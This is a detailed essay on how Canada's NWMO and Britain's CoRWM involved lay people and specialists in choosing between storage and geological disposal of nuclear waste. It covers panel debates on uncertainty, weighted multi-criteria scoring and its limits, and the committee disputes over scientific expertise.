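Seven months after the last session, five specialists spoke much more openly about what they did not know. Royal Roads University's *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Management of Nuclear Waste* (2004) is the transcript of their two-hour online discussion, held for NWMO on 26 October, in which the audience could send in questions. The moderator, Ann Dale, asked the panel to imagine explaining the waste to a grandmother in northern Ontario who had no degree but plenty of common sense. Dale began by checking "the facts", such as the number of fuel bundles.

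Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, objected at once. He said that some claims are wrong, but that there can be several equally valid ways of looking at a problem, and choosing which facts to include already steers the discussion. Later, he described a review of 63 detailed studies of the risks of eight ways to generate electricity. Each study gave precise results, but the optimistic and pessimistic results differed by a factor of several thousand. He argued that with such a spread, an analyst could make almost any technology look best.

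The panel also differed on how to plan for the distant future. William Leiss, a specialist in risk management, said that long-term uncertainty could be handled only by "disciplined guesswork", which meant imagining what society might become and then working back to a decision today. Kai Lee, an American professor of environmental studies, preferred to think one generation ahead, with each generation passing on lower risks and more resources for dealing with surprises. He thought this might justify geological disposal or a central store that allowed the fuel to be retrieved, but he was sceptical about leaving it at the reactors. His rule resembles the combination that the 462 participants had reached, and it also leaves open which method to use.

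The specialists raised points about access to the fuel that would have been useful to the participants. Leiss believed that nobody would ever want to reprocess it. Norman Rubin of Energy Probe, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, warned that after 150 to 200 years the most intense radiation would have faded enough to make it much easier to extract material for weapons. Keeping the fuel accessible therefore becomes riskier as the radiation protecting it from thieves declines.

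The discussion then broke down over how long the waste stays dangerous, which a lay person might well consider a basic question. David Shoesmith, a chemist who had earlier defended the rejected disposal concept, said the waste's radiological toxicity would fall to the level of the original ore in 300 to 1,000 years. Rubin replied that this was true only of penetrating radiation, and that material people might swallow would stay dangerous for on the order of at least 100,000 years. Neither man gave way, and Dale moved on to another audience question. Posiva's estimates for Finland, which separate the two hazards, support Rubin's distinction.

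She had already admitted that she was "still no clearer" on what her risks were under each option. At the end, Stirling looked through the audience's unanswered questions and found that many were about scientific details. Like the people in the early dialogue sessions, the audience wanted to discuss the technology. Being frank about uncertainty helped explain why specialists disagreed, but it could not replace clear answers where evidence was available.

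Lee thought that citizens could trust another lay person who had taken the time to learn the technical issues, perhaps more than they would trust an expert. Shoesmith accepted that trust in specialists' figures should rest on a "right to interrogate us". The participants in the twelve cities had had little opportunity to question specialists in this way.

### Who controlled the framing

Stirling also distinguished public involvement that opens up a discussion, by adding questions and possibilities, from involvement that closes it down, by helping institutions justify a decision. He saw a place for both, but thought the pressure to build trust favoured closing down, and that this might apply to some extent to NWMO too.

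Darrin Durant of York University in Toronto went further in *Strategic Action in Nuclear Waste Disposal*, a 2006 conference paper that describes NWMO's consultation as "strategic adaptation", a term from research on SKB. The nuclear industry had wanted a deep repository before the Seaborn hearings. NWMO eventually recommended adaptive phased management, which still ended with a deep repository but proceeded in steps and allowed for monitoring and possible retrieval. In Durant's view, dialogue helped NWMO win acceptance for an old technical preference. The public could discuss the social effects of a plan, but NWMO decided which questions counted as technical and kept the future of nuclear power out of the study.

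NWMO's president had given a very different account the year before. In *The Continuing Quest*, Dowdeswell (2005) presented the participants' six core values as part of the basis for a new assessment framework. Its eight objectives included adaptability and fairness, and fairness covered public engagement in key decisions. She also linked the emerging idea of a phased plan to what Canadians had told NWMO. Even Rubin, a long-standing critic of the industry, said in the October discussion that NWMO had "done more to involve Canadians in this discussion than anybody in history", although he thought the public had had too little say in choosing the questions.

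Durant's claim about motive is hard to test, because a developer that listened to the public and one that merely repackaged its plan could both have added flexibility after hearing people ask for it. The claim about control is easier to check by comparing what participants asked for with NWMO's objectives. Adaptability became one of the eight objectives. But all eight sessions in the three provinces with nuclear power also agreed that Canadians should use less energy to produce less waste, and none of the objectives covers that. The framework grew out of ten questions that NWMO published in November 2003, before the sessions began, though Dowdeswell said these reflected earlier conversations with the public.

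Some of this restriction came from the law. Leiss pointed out that parliament had asked NWMO only for a recommendation on the existing waste stream. That answers part of the criticism of NWMO, but participants still had to work within limits they had not chosen. Some of them complained that the subject was too narrow without a wider discussion of energy policy. Leiss did not think the waste decision was tied to building new reactors, but he acknowledged that people suspected a link. Stirling thought that discussing nuclear power and its waste together might soften some entrenched positions.

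The Canadian political scientist Genevieve Fuji Johnson (2007) assessed the whole consultation, including the twelve-city dialogue, in *The discourse of democracy in Canadian nuclear waste management policy*. She judged it on inclusion, equality, reciprocity, agreement and integration, and found the designs impressive but concluded that the process fell short on every criterion. Johnson (2008) nonetheless defends public deliberation in *Deliberative Democracy for the Future* as the best approach to policies that involve risk and obligations to future generations.

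Johnson (2009) gave a political explanation for the shortfall. *Deliberative Democratic Practices in Canada* compared NWMO with a Nova Scotia power company and Toronto's public housing corporation. Only the housing corporation, which ran a participatory budgeting process, had begun to give citizens real power over policy, and Johnson attributed the difference mainly to the motivation of those in charge. If she is right, better workbooks and longer question times would have improved the 2004 dialogue without giving participants control over what NWMO did with their answers.

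## Experts score the options, the public weighs them

Participants in the 2004 dialogue told NWMO what they valued, but the dialogue did not show how a change in those values would affect the choice between storage and disposal. Multi-criteria decision analysis can show this. Analysts score each option on several criteria, weight the criteria and add up the weighted scores. The method is attractive for public deliberation because specialists can judge how well each option would perform while lay people judge how much each kind of performance matters. Canada applied it to spent fuel in 2004, and a British committee applied it to a wider range of radioactive waste before reporting in 2006.

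### Scores, weights and swings

Suppose a committee has to choose between disposal and storage, cares only about safety and flexibility, and scores both options from 0 to 100 on each. The scores in this example are invented.

| Invented scores | Safety | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Disposal | 80 | 30 |
| Storage | 50 | 80 |

If safety carries a share w of the weight, flexibility carries the rest, 1 − w. The totals are:

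disposal = 80w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 50w

storage = 50w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 30w.

Disposal scores higher than storage once w, the weight on safety, passes 62.5 per cent. Someone who puts 70 per cent of the weight on safety should prefer disposal, by 65 points to 59, while someone who splits the weight equally should prefer storage, by 65 to 55. These two people can accept the same scores and still disagree, and they can see that only their weights differ.

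The weights people give to safety and flexibility mean little until they know how much of each is at stake. A tenant may care a great deal about rent and still ignore it when choosing between two flats whose rents differ by £5 a month. Swing weighting therefore asks people to compare specific improvements, or swings. A person imagines an option with the worst score on every criterion and picks the one criterion they would most like to raise from worst to best. That criterion gets the largest weight. If safety and flexibility are the only criteria, and raising flexibility would be worth half as much to them as raising safety, safety gets two thirds of the weight and flexibility one third.

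Adding up the scores also assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, which some people will reject. An option with a very poor safety score can still win if it does well enough on other criteria. Someone who thinks no amount of flexibility can make up for contaminated drinking water has no good way to express that in a weighted sum.

### Canada's nine assessors

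In early 2004, NWMO brought together nine people, chaired by Michael Ben-Eli, to compare storage at the reactors, central storage and a deep repository. They included the risk specialist William Leiss and Anthony Hodge, the NWMO adviser who later described the scenario exercise. The team used multi-attribute utility analysis, a form of multi-criteria decision analysis that developed from the decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s.

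*Assessing the Options* (Ben-Eli, Neate and colleagues, 2004) used eight objectives as criteria. Two covered health and safety, one for the public and one for workers, and the other six were adaptability, security, fairness, economic viability, community well-being and environmental integrity. Each objective had to describe an end rather than a means, so the team treated public participation as one of many factors under fairness, community well-being and adaptability, not as a separate objective. The team acknowledged that it did not feel able to anticipate the perspective of Aboriginal peoples, and said this perspective would have to be added to the assessment later. It still scored community well-being.

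For each objective, the assessors drew an influence diagram, a map of the factors that affect it, with arrows showing what influences what. In the diagram for public health and safety, three factors lead directly to the objective: how many people are at risk, how serious the consequences would be for each person, and how likely those consequences are. The factors lower down are vehicle accidents, decaying barriers, people who unknowingly break into the store, and the effectiveness of safety institutions.

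Each assessor worked up the diagram from the bottom and coloured the factors on a nine-step scale from green, for no significant problem, to red, for a possibly unacceptable one. The colour they gave the objective itself became a score, from 100 for green down to 0 for red in steps of 12.5. The assessors then explained their reasons to one another and could change their scores. They scored every objective twice, once for the first 175 years and once for the time after that, except fairness, which already compares generations. Each assessor gave 45 scores in total.

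Ben-Eli and colleagues acknowledged that ideas about what might happen to society often rested on "gut feeling".

| Objective | First 175 years | After 175 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (one score for all time) | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest | – |
| Public health and safety | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest |
| Worker health and safety | Reactor sites highest, central storage lowest | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest |
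| Community well-being | Nearly equal | Disposal highest |
| Security | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest |
| Environmental integrity | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest | Disposal highest, reactor sites lowest |
| Economic viability | Reactor sites highest | Disposal highest |
| Adaptability | Nearly equal, disposal slightly behind | Disposal highest, reactor sites poor |

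These rankings use the team's average scores. Disposal ranked first on almost everything in the long term, mainly because it would need no guards, repairs or funding after closure. In the short term, it involved mining, transport and very high costs.

### Publishing disagreement as a range

The team published a range of scores alongside each average to show how far the assessors disagreed. It drew the ranges as bars on charts without printing the figures, so readers have to estimate most of them by eye. The text does give the low end of the range for the long-term economic viability of storage at the reactors, which was zero because some assessors thought that a political or economic crisis could leave one or more of the sites without money. By contrast, disposal scored at the "ideal" level for long-term worker safety, since nobody would work at the site after closure.

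Most of the ranges were wide, and those for the three options almost always overlapped at their ends. On community well-being in the first 175 years, all three ranges were wide, and those for the two options that required a new site extended lowest. Some assessors believed building in a new place would always disrupt communities more than leaving the waste where it was. Disposal also had a wide range on fairness. Assessors who gave it high marks liked that it relieved later generations of a burden, while those who gave it lower marks thought it took away too much of those generations' freedom to choose.

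The published ranges understate the disagreement. If only one person had given the highest or lowest score, the team left that score out of the range and, when calculating the average, replaced it with the nearest remaining score. Suppose nine assessors give an option 20, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75 and 95. The average would rise from about 63 to 65, and the published range would be 55 to 75, so readers would not learn that one assessor considered the option close to unacceptable.

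Ben-Eli and colleagues defended the rule as a way to stop any one person from skewing the result with unrealistic scores, and they were satisfied that the final ranges reflected the team's collective view. The precaution is reasonable when the others can tell that a score is unrealistic, but under deep uncertainty they often can't. The person with the odd score may have a different and defensible idea of how the next thousand years will go. The charts could easily have shown the missing scores as dots.

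The zero for economic viability is also a problem because good marks elsewhere can offset it in a weighted sum, even though zero on the team's scale meant "an extremely poor, unacceptable level of performance". An assessor who thought storage at the reactors was financially unacceptable had a reason to reject it outright, whatever its total score.

### Values inside the scores

Lee Merkhofer, a consultant who worked with the team, wrote in *Preparation for Participating in an Abbreviated Application of the NWMO Assessment Team* (2005) that the method attempts to separate technical judgments about performance from value judgments about importance. The fairness scores show how difficult that is. When the assessors scored the options on fairness, they decided whether it is fairer to spare later generations a burden or to leave them a choice. That is a value judgment, and they made it before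 anyone had assigned a weight.

Adaptability had a similar problem. The team defined it broadly, so an option could score well for withstanding surprises as well as for being easy to change. The team reasoned that flexibility matters less when an option is less likely to go wrong. This helped disposal get the highest long-term score for adaptability, even though closing a repository makes the fuel much harder to retrieve. Resistance to surprises had also helped disposal on safety, security and the environment. Ben-Eli and colleagues argued that one factor can count under several objectives if it has several effects, as a leak does when it harms both people and wildlife. That argument is less convincing for adaptability, because a repository can stay safe without giving anyone more choice.

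Many participants in the 2004 dialogue had asked for a narrower kind of adaptability, in which later generations could reach the fuel. By that definition, storage would probably have scored higher. The team had only early findings from the dialogue, whose final report came out after the team's.

Even the costs depended partly on a value judgment. The waste owners put the undiscounted cost of a repository at 16.2 billion Canadian dollars, compared with 17.6 to 25.7 billion for storage at the reactors and 15.7 to 20 billion for central storage. With a discount rate of 3.25 per cent a year, the repository cost 6.2 billion, reactor storage 2.3 to 4.4 billion and central storage 3.1 to 3.8 billion. The repository was therefore either among the cheaper options or clearly the most expensive, depending on how much one discounts later spending. The storage estimates also covered only 300 years, although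 storage would need funding for thousands, so the assessors had to consider whether the funding would last as well as what each option would cost. A lay reader who saw only an economic score could not tell how much of it came from the discount rate.

### Why the weights hardly mattered

After scoring the options, the team averaged its members' own weights and then tried four other sets, each emphasising a different concern. The table shows the weights in per cent.

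| Objective | Team's average | Security | Environment | Economy | Community and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Public health and safety | 18 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Worker health and safety | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Community well-being | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 26 |
| Security | 18 | 40 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Economic viability | 9 | 6 | 6 | 43 | 4 |
| Environmental integrity | 20 | 15 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
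| Adaptability | 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Disposal came first under all five. With the average scores, a storage option could win only if someone valued the first 175 years far more than all later years and, within that period, put nearly all the weight on worker safety, economic viability and adaptability. Ben-Eli and colleagues had not expected one option to lead so consistently. They concluded that people who disagreed about the waste probably differed more over what Canada would be like in the distant future, and how the options would perform then, than over how important each objective was. When they rescored the options under three of NWMO's scenarios, storage matched disposal only when institutions stayed strong, which supported this conclusion.

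The team also recalculated the totals using the low end of every range, then the high end, and disposal scored higher both times under the team's own weights. But each recalculation was either pessimistic about both options or optimistic about both. Someone who distrusts calculations about rock but trusts governments to look after a building would combine low scores for disposal with high scores for storage. Because the ranges overlapped at their ends, that combination could have reversed the order on many of the objectives, but the team did not report a total for it.

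This result is a problem for public participation, because if specialists score the options and the public weighs them, the public controls the part of the calculation that made almost no difference in Canada. A citizen who opposed disposal could not have changed the outcome with any ordinary set of weights and would have had to challenge the scores. The nine assessors, rather than the public, set the Canadian weights, and they devised the four alternative sets to represent views that other Canadians might hold. The finding suggests that people planning a deliberation should spend less time on ranking values and more on asking specialists why they expect a store or a repository to fail.

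### Forty-five diagrams before a Saturday workshop

NWMO did open the scores to challenge. It asked three people to comment on the team's report (NWMO, *Assessments*). It also held four dialogue sessions in Ontario, Quebec and New Brunswick, where people representing various interests discussed the framework and the strengths and limitations of the options (Hardy Stevenson and Associates, *Final Report on the Dialogues*). It then scheduled a workshop for 24 September 2005 at which participants would redo the assessment. By law, NWMO had to send the government its recommendation by 15 November, less than eight weeks later.

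NWMO mainly wanted participants to understand thoroughly how the team had worked, but it also hoped for an independent evaluation of the three options. The team's work had taken several months, so participants had to accept its eight objectives and do most of the scoring at home. NWMO's *Scoring Instructions* provided the influence diagrams as ballots, with a separate copy for each option and period. Seven objectives needed six copies each and fairness needed three, which made 45 diagrams to read, colour in and annotate by hand. Participants could add factors they thought were missing.

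In slides for the workshop, NWMO (2005) proposed sensible rules for the day. Each person would first give their colours and reasons, and nobody would argue about them until the organisers had recorded everyone's. Those with the highest and lowest scores would then defend them before a final vote. This would make it harder for a confident early speaker to sway the group, and people with unusual scores could explain them before the outlier rule removed those scores from the range.

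To set the weights, each participant would receive 100 poker chips. They would imagine that Canada had chosen an option combining the worst features of all three, decide which objective they would most like to raise to the ideal level, and divide the chips according to how much they valued each improvement. The analysts would then convert the chips to full-scale weights. If the worst option scored 60 on an objective and a participant put 10 chips on raising it to 100, those chips would cover 40 points, so the full 100-point scale would be worth 25 chips. Poker chips make the trade-off easy to grasp, because a participant who wants to put more on security has to put less on something else.

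But the evaluation could hardly be independent. Merkhofer asked participants to read *Assessing the Options* before they scored anything, so they would already know that disposal had ranked highest. The sample ballot in his instructions included a team member's notes calling storage at the reactors "relatively risky" and listing several reasons. The slides on the morning's agenda repeated that disposal had ranked highest under every set of weights. Merkhofer also assumed that participants had an up-to-date understanding of the subject, which most lay people would have lacked. The workshop was well designed to teach participants how the nine assessors had thought, but scores produced this way would be poor evidence that other people agreed with them.

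Robertson, a critic of the assessment, complained that few people would read through some 200 influences. The eight published diagrams contain well over 200 factors in total, and a participant who considered every factor on all 45 ballots would have made more than a thousand judgments at home. NWMO valued the method for its transparency, and it did put every assumption on paper, but there were so many that only a specialist or a very determined opponent was likely to check them.

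### Public weights in Britain

CoRWM, the committee that British ministers set up in 2003, gave the public a more direct part in the calculation. *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* (Dietz and Morton, 2011) describes the process and compares it with the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Simon Dietz and Alec Morton, academics at the London School of Economics, acknowledge that Dietz had worked on the Stern Review and that Morton had belonged to the team of consultants that ran CoRWM's decision analysis.

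CoRWM drew up a long list of ways to manage the waste and eliminated some early. Specialists then scored the remaining options at workshops attended mainly by scientists and other experts. The committee's headline criteria covered public safety in the first 300 years and afterwards, worker safety, security, the environment, social and economic effects, local amenity, the burden on future generations, ease of implementation, flexibility and cost. Members of the public and stakeholders gave their views on how much these criteria mattered, and committee members used those views when they set the weights in a series of meetings.

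CoRWM also tested how far it could shift the weights, within the range of views it had heard, before the result changed. Geological disposal stayed ahead of storage under most of the weights CoRWM tried, much as it had in Canada. The members based their decision on a separate judgment of how each option performed as a whole, not on the totals alone, and in July 2006 they endorsed geological disposal as "the best available approach" within the present state of knowledge.

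An overall judgment of this kind lets committee members question a weighted sum when none of them believes the result. They can ask whether a criterion is badly defined or a score is wrong, and the Canadian adaptability score would have been a good candidate for such a check. But citizens can no longer follow their own weights through to the recommendation, because the members may have decided on other grounds. CoRWM reduced this problem by reporting its thinking to its citizens' panels and stakeholder groups as it went along. In Dietz and Morton's account, people could see that the committee had considered what they said, even when it disagreed.

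### Uncertainty left in words

Dietz and Morton considered both British reviews fit for purpose, but thought CoRWM had handled uncertainty less well than the Stern Review. Stern's team ran models many times with different inputs and reported the spread of results. CoRWM turned uncertain matters into criteria such as public safety and flexibility, scored each option on them, and traded the scores off against one another. It also described the uncertainties at length, but did not quantify them. It told readers that scientists were confident in the general idea of geological disposal, that new doubts might arise at a specific site, and that the scientists' links with the nuclear industry might have biased them.

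CoRWM's vague statement of uncertainty made it easier for ministers to do little about it. The committee recommended an "intensified programme of research and development" into long-term safety but did not make clear how much research the uncertainties called for. The government replied equivocally and committed no new money, and at least one CoRWM member later said he was disappointed.

The committee's instructions probably contributed. They called for criteria but not scenarios, and earlier British work on radioactive waste had used similar scoring methods. A reviewer mentioned probabilistic methods early on, but CoRWM does not seem to have pursued them. Dietz and Morton would have liked the committee to use tools such as decision trees, which set out choices and chance events in order and attach a probability to each event. A tree could have shown, for example, which monitoring results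 would lead later managers to seal the repository, keep it open or remove the waste.

In the invented example, giving only a single score can hide uncertainty that changes the result. Suppose specialists agree on everything except disposal's safety score, which might be anywhere from 60 to 95. If that score is s, disposal wins when the weight on safety is greater than 50 ÷ s. Safety therefore needs about 53 per cent of the weight if the score is 95, and about 83 per cent if it is 60. Citizens who agree to put 70 per cent on safety would choose disposal if they heard only a score of 80, but storage would win if the true score were 60. They might believe that their values had decided the result when it depended on which score the specialists chose to give them.

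Dietz and Morton's diagnosis is persuasive, but their remedy works only for some of the uncertainty. A decision tree needs probabilities, and specialists who disagree about how copper corrodes or whether governments will last cannot supply agreed ones. Even the Stern Review had to rely on unmodelled evidence for some climate risks because scientists understood them too poorly to model. For uncertainties like these, the threshold at which the decision would change is more useful. Analysts can work out that a safety score of 60 would change the decision without knowing how likely that score is, and specialists can then consider what would have to go wrong for the score to fall that low.

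### How much analysis lay people can use

Dietz and Morton also discuss an objection to their proposal: a review cannot be both intensely technical and widely participative, because lay people drop out and experts take over as the technical detail grows. They accept that there may be some truth in this, but argue that repeated meetings, like those of CoRWM's citizens' panels, can help by giving people a chance to learn. They also point out that the Stern Review concentrated its main ethical judgments in a few numbers that determined the discount rate, and that outsiders could have debated those numbers without mastering the models. Stern did not ask the public about them, and critics attacked the review for not showing how far its conclusions depended on that rate.

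The Canadian ballots support the objection. Merkhofer and the assessors had tried to make every influence visible, which produced a task that few lay people could have finished. But the size of the model caused this problem more than the arithmetic did. A person who cannot assess 45 diagrams can still understand that disposal wins if safety gets more than 62.5 per cent of the weight, and can ask what that figure depends on. In the invented example, a group that gives safety 70 per cent of the weight would switch to storage if disposal's safety score fell below about 71. Its members could ask a corrosion chemist and a geologist what would push the score below that number.

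## Lay panels question specialists: the UK committee of 2003 to 2006

In 2005 and 2006 CoRWM ran four citizens' panels in which lay people could put such questions to specialists. Each panel was a small recruited group that met several times to learn about the waste and give its views. The panels were part of a review that involved about 5,000 people, according to CoRWM's final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006). Keith Baverstock and David Ball, who left the committee halfway through the review, thought it had put so much effort into consulting the public that it neglected the science.

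### A mixed committee that met in public

Ministers picked CoRWM's dozen or so members for their different backgrounds, and none represented an organisation. The chair, Gordon MacKerron, was an economist and energy consultant. The others included nuclear consultants, academics and a former chair of Greenpeace UK (Espejo, 2006, *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes*). Ministers appointed nobody to speak for the area around Sellafield, where most of the high-level waste was already stored. Espejo's paper was a case study for a European project on communities and nuclear waste. Participants in that project complained that people in Cumbria felt disempowered, and that those in Copeland, the district around Sellafield, feared they would get the waste by default.

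The committee met in cities around the country and took questions from the public. It also chose its shortlist, compared the options and debated its recommendations in open session. Faulkland Associates, the consultancy that evaluated CoRWM's work independently, knew of no equivalent body that had done anything comparable. However, members held some private sessions on drafting the final report, and CoRWM did not publish the full note of a meeting at which senior scientists reviewed its use of science.

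CoRWM consulted the public and interested organisations in four rounds.

| Round | What CoRWM asked about | What the citizens' panels did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 to January 2005 | The types of waste, 15 possible methods and the tests for eliminating them | Not yet set up |
| April to June 2005 | The proposed shortlist and the criteria for comparing options | Received a briefing and discussed what mattered to them |
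| October 2005 to February 2006 | How well the options performed and how much each criterion mattered | Questioned specialists, weighed the criteria and gave their preferences |
| May 2006 | The draft recommendations | Reviewed the drafts and the harder ethical issues |

### A day with the specialists

In the first round, CoRWM tried out its approach on eight discussion groups of eight people, who met twice for two hours. They received a leaflet beforehand and some basic facts at the meetings. Many had barely heard of radioactive waste, yet by the end of the second session they were commenting on the list of methods. Most wanted more information, particularly technical information.

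CoRWM then set up the four panels, in Scotland, Wales, and the north and south of England, with 12 to 16 people in each. Recruiters looked for a mix of age, gender and social class, and excluded people who worked for the nuclear industry or belonged to an anti-nuclear group. With at most 64 members in total, the panels could not represent the country statistically, and CoRWM claimed only that they gave a good understanding of the range of public views.

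The panels asked to meet specialists before they assessed any options, and CoRWM set aside almost the whole first day of the second meeting for this. It recruited four or five specialists for each panel, with differing views on the technical and ethical issues. They gave short presentations and spent the rest of the time answering questions. Several of the specialists praised the quality of the debate. Participants in Canada's 2004 dialogue had not had the chance to hear specialists disagree and ask them why.

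But the panels had little formal say over the technical judgments. They weighed the criteria, while CoRWM collected comments on the specialists' scores at stakeholder events and through its website. A panel member who doubted a specialist's account of how a repository would behave could say so in discussion or favour storage, but the panels' task did not include proposing a different score.

### Church groups, women's institutes and 15 schools

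CoRWM also wanted to know what people would think after a shorter introduction. It published a discussion guide with basic information and simple questions, and invited existing groups, such as church groups and women's institutes, to spend about an hour on it. It received replies from 568 groups, many of them from schools. These groups had chosen to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thought, despite their number.

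In a separate project in Bedfordshire, 1,305 students aged 11 to 18 took part from 15 schools. A smaller group learned the basics, researched some questions, and then designed a way to ask their fellow students how important each criterion was. This allowed the larger number to take part, according to *Radioactive waste decisions*, an article for school students (Sutcliffe, 2007). Students from all 15 schools later presented their findings at a conference with committee members.

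The panels, the guide groups and the students gave broadly similar weights to most criteria, but the guide groups and students gave less weight to flexibility and to the burden on future generations than the panels did. CoRWM suggested that they might have had less time to deliberate on these issues. That is plausible, since neither consideration is obvious to someone new to the subject, but the three groups also differed in age and in how they came to take part. Comparing each panel's views before and after its day with the specialists would give better evidence of what the questioning changed.

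### Two majorities in the same votes

All three exercises asked people to choose between storage and different forms of disposal. One was phased disposal, which would keep a filled repository open for up to 300 years so that later generations could decide when to close it. CoRWM members could not agree on what these choices meant.

One member grouped phased disposal with storage, because both would let people take the waste out again. On this count, 61 per cent of the panels' preferences, 61 per cent of the guide's and 58 per cent of the schools' were for options that allowed this. Several other members grouped phased disposal with the other forms of disposal, and found majorities of 60, 63 and 97 per cent for disposal.

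If everyone chose either storage or disposal, these totals also give the share for each option. In the panels, 60 per cent chose disposal, so 40 per cent chose storage. Storage and phased disposal, the retrievable options, together made up 61 per cent, so 21 per cent chose phased disposal.

| Derived shares | Storage | Phased disposal | Other disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panels | 40% | 21% | 39% |
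| Discussion guide | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Schools project | 3% | 55% | 42% |

After a day of questioning specialists, the panels were therefore almost evenly split between storage and forms of disposal that did not keep the repository open. The panels were so small that one percentage point was less than one person. Adding the fifth who preferred phased disposal to either side made a majority. CoRWM acknowledged that there was almost certainly no definitive answer to what these participants had wanted most, and that they had probably hoped to get the best of both worlds. The Canadian participants who wanted to act now but keep access to the fuel had combined the same two wishes.

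The panels' members met again in May 2006, in London and Glasgow, to review the draft recommendations, and they appeared to confirm that they wanted some form of disposal. All the groups expressed confidence in the recommendations as a package. Some members who had preferred storage may still have preferred it, because the package also included decades of secure storage and regular reviews. The panels thought it essential to the plan's success to include the proposals for carrying it out, such as seeking willing communities.

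Their views also affected what CoRWM recommended. Its members unanimously preferred to start closing a repository as soon as practicable, which even then would be at least a century away. Some wanted to recommend this, arguing that centuries of open tunnels would burden later generations. Others did not want to override the many citizens and organisations who had supported phased disposal. The committee stated its preference but left the question open for further public debate.

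### How CoRWM worded its confidence

The first recommendation begins "Within the present state of knowledge" and describes geological disposal as the best available approach "when compared with the risks associated with other methods of management". Members had agreed on this comparison while discussing the draft. It makes the claim narrower than it may look, because someone can accept that a repository is a better option than guarding stores for several hundred years without believing that anyone has proved it safe for 100,000 years.

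CoRWM's other recommendations reflected this caution. It called for more intensive research into long-term safety and for decisions that could change if a better method appeared. It wanted new stores to last at least 100 years, because a repository might come late or "may never be constructed". CoRWM also took no position on new nuclear power stations, because it feared that people would treat its advice on existing, unavoidable waste as permission to create more.

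The report set out the technical arguments for and against disposal. Supporters pointed to rock that had been stable for millions of years and to barriers that would slow any escape. Sceptics replied that containers might corrode quickly, that clay or cement might crack, and that excavation itself could damage the rock. Even the supporters' case included a worst-case dose to the most exposed people, 200,000 years from now, of about 10 mSv a year, or about five times the average natural background in Britain. The most likely dose was negligible, and a repository could still meet the British risk guidance if the worst-case dose were unlikely enough.

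The Low Level Radiation Campaign, a group that considers radiation more harmful than official estimates suggest, challenged the health figures. CoRWM had the worst case recalculated using the campaign's assumptions, and the risk roughly doubled. The campaign then proposed new factors for uranium that would have raised the risk about 25-fold, but it had not published the basis for them. Most CoRWM members were unconvinced, but one thought the campaign's views might be credible and considered even the original worst case too great a risk.

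A member also recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated long-term safety. All the members still endorsed the full package. CoRWM reported these objections with unusual candor, but readers had to read beyond the headline recommendation to find them.

### The dispute about science

Baverstock and Ball were specialists in risk, and Baverstock's field was the health effects of radiation. They gave their side of the dispute in *Editorial* (Baverstock and Ball, 2008), three years after they left the committee. They wrote that a group of nearly half the members took control at the first meetings, in January 2004, and that the committee became hostile to expertise of any kind. They quoted one colleague as wanting "science on tap not on top".

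Baverstock and Ball complained mainly about how CoRWM used its time. They said it spent six months testing a consultation method called deliberative mapping without first defining what would count as success, then took 16 months to eliminate unlikely options, including firing the waste into the Sun. Meanwhile, they said, it had no strategy for dealing with the science and engineering. In October 2004 they sent their concerns in a letter to MacKerron, with a copy to a senior official in the Scottish government. An inquiry followed, and by May 2005 Ball had resigned and the government had dismissed Baverstock. According to the two men, CoRWM did not replace its only health expert.

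The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had published similar criticism in December 2004. Baverstock and Ball quote its doubt that CoRWM was even an "intelligent customer" for technical advice, meaning a body that knows enough to judge the advice it buys. The Lords committee urged the government to add members with expertise in earth science, materials or civil engineering, or to set up a technical sub-committee. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it was also astonished that ministers had made CoRWM start from a blank sheet of paper.

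MacKerron told the magazine in March 2005 that "it is not our fault if we are the wrong committee", since the members had not appointed themselves. He added that they had deliberately done little science at first because most options would fail on simpler grounds. Disposal under the seabed, for example, was technically feasible but would breach international treaties. The government argued that CoRWM's job was to oversee an assessment, not to be a scientific adviser as such.

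MacKerron's argument holds for rockets but not for the choice between storage and disposal, which needed detailed science. CoRWM arranged most of that science late. After the criticism, it brought in the geologist Geoffrey Boulton, and the environment department's chief scientist set up a panel to advise on the committee's use of science. About 70 specialists in seven panels then judged how the shortlisted options would perform. Baverstock and Ball had left by then, so their first-hand account covers only the period when CoRWM did the least science. The discussion guide also appeared after they left, but in 2008 they still maintained that the committee had produced nothing worthwhile to educate the public.

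The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, agreed with part of their criticism. In *The long-term management of radioactive waste*, published before CoRWM finished its work, the society urged the committee to engage more effectively with scientists and recommended a successor with "much stronger scientific capacity". But it also told CoRWM that the committee had understated the confidence people could place in disposal at British sites, so more scientific advice would not necessarily have made the committee's conclusions more cautious. Greenpeace, by contrast, considered the long-term threat from a repository impossible to assess with current science.

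In July 2006, the Royal Society welcomed the draft recommendation for disposal but hoped the final report would give a more detailed scientific rationale (*CoRWM*, 2006). A year later, the Lords committee called the final report "well balanced" but maintained that public engagement had taken time from scientific analysis. Baverstock and Ball suspected that the Lords were pleased because CoRWM had reached the conclusion the Lords had favoured since 1999. The two also asked what spending about £7 million had achieved if the public was no more persuaded than before and the engineering questions remained open.

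Their suspicion is reasonable, because agreement with the prevailing expert view does not show that the process was sound. But they judged the public work mainly by whether it improved the science or changed national opinion, while CoRWM also used it to decide which conditions should accompany disposal. The condition that communities should know what waste they would receive, and be able to reject any substantial addition, came largely from the consultation.

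### What the independent evaluator found

Espejo reports that Faulkland Associates gave a more favourable verdict overall but found problems on both the public and the scientific sides. CoRWM had completed its shortlist before most of the reports on the first consultation were final. This left the evaluators with "a sense of unease", because participants could conclude that members had decided without properly considering public views. CoRWM maintained that members attended the events and ratified no decision that depended on public feedback until they had fully considered that feedback. Both statements may be true, but participants would have had difficulty telling whether their views had arrived in time.

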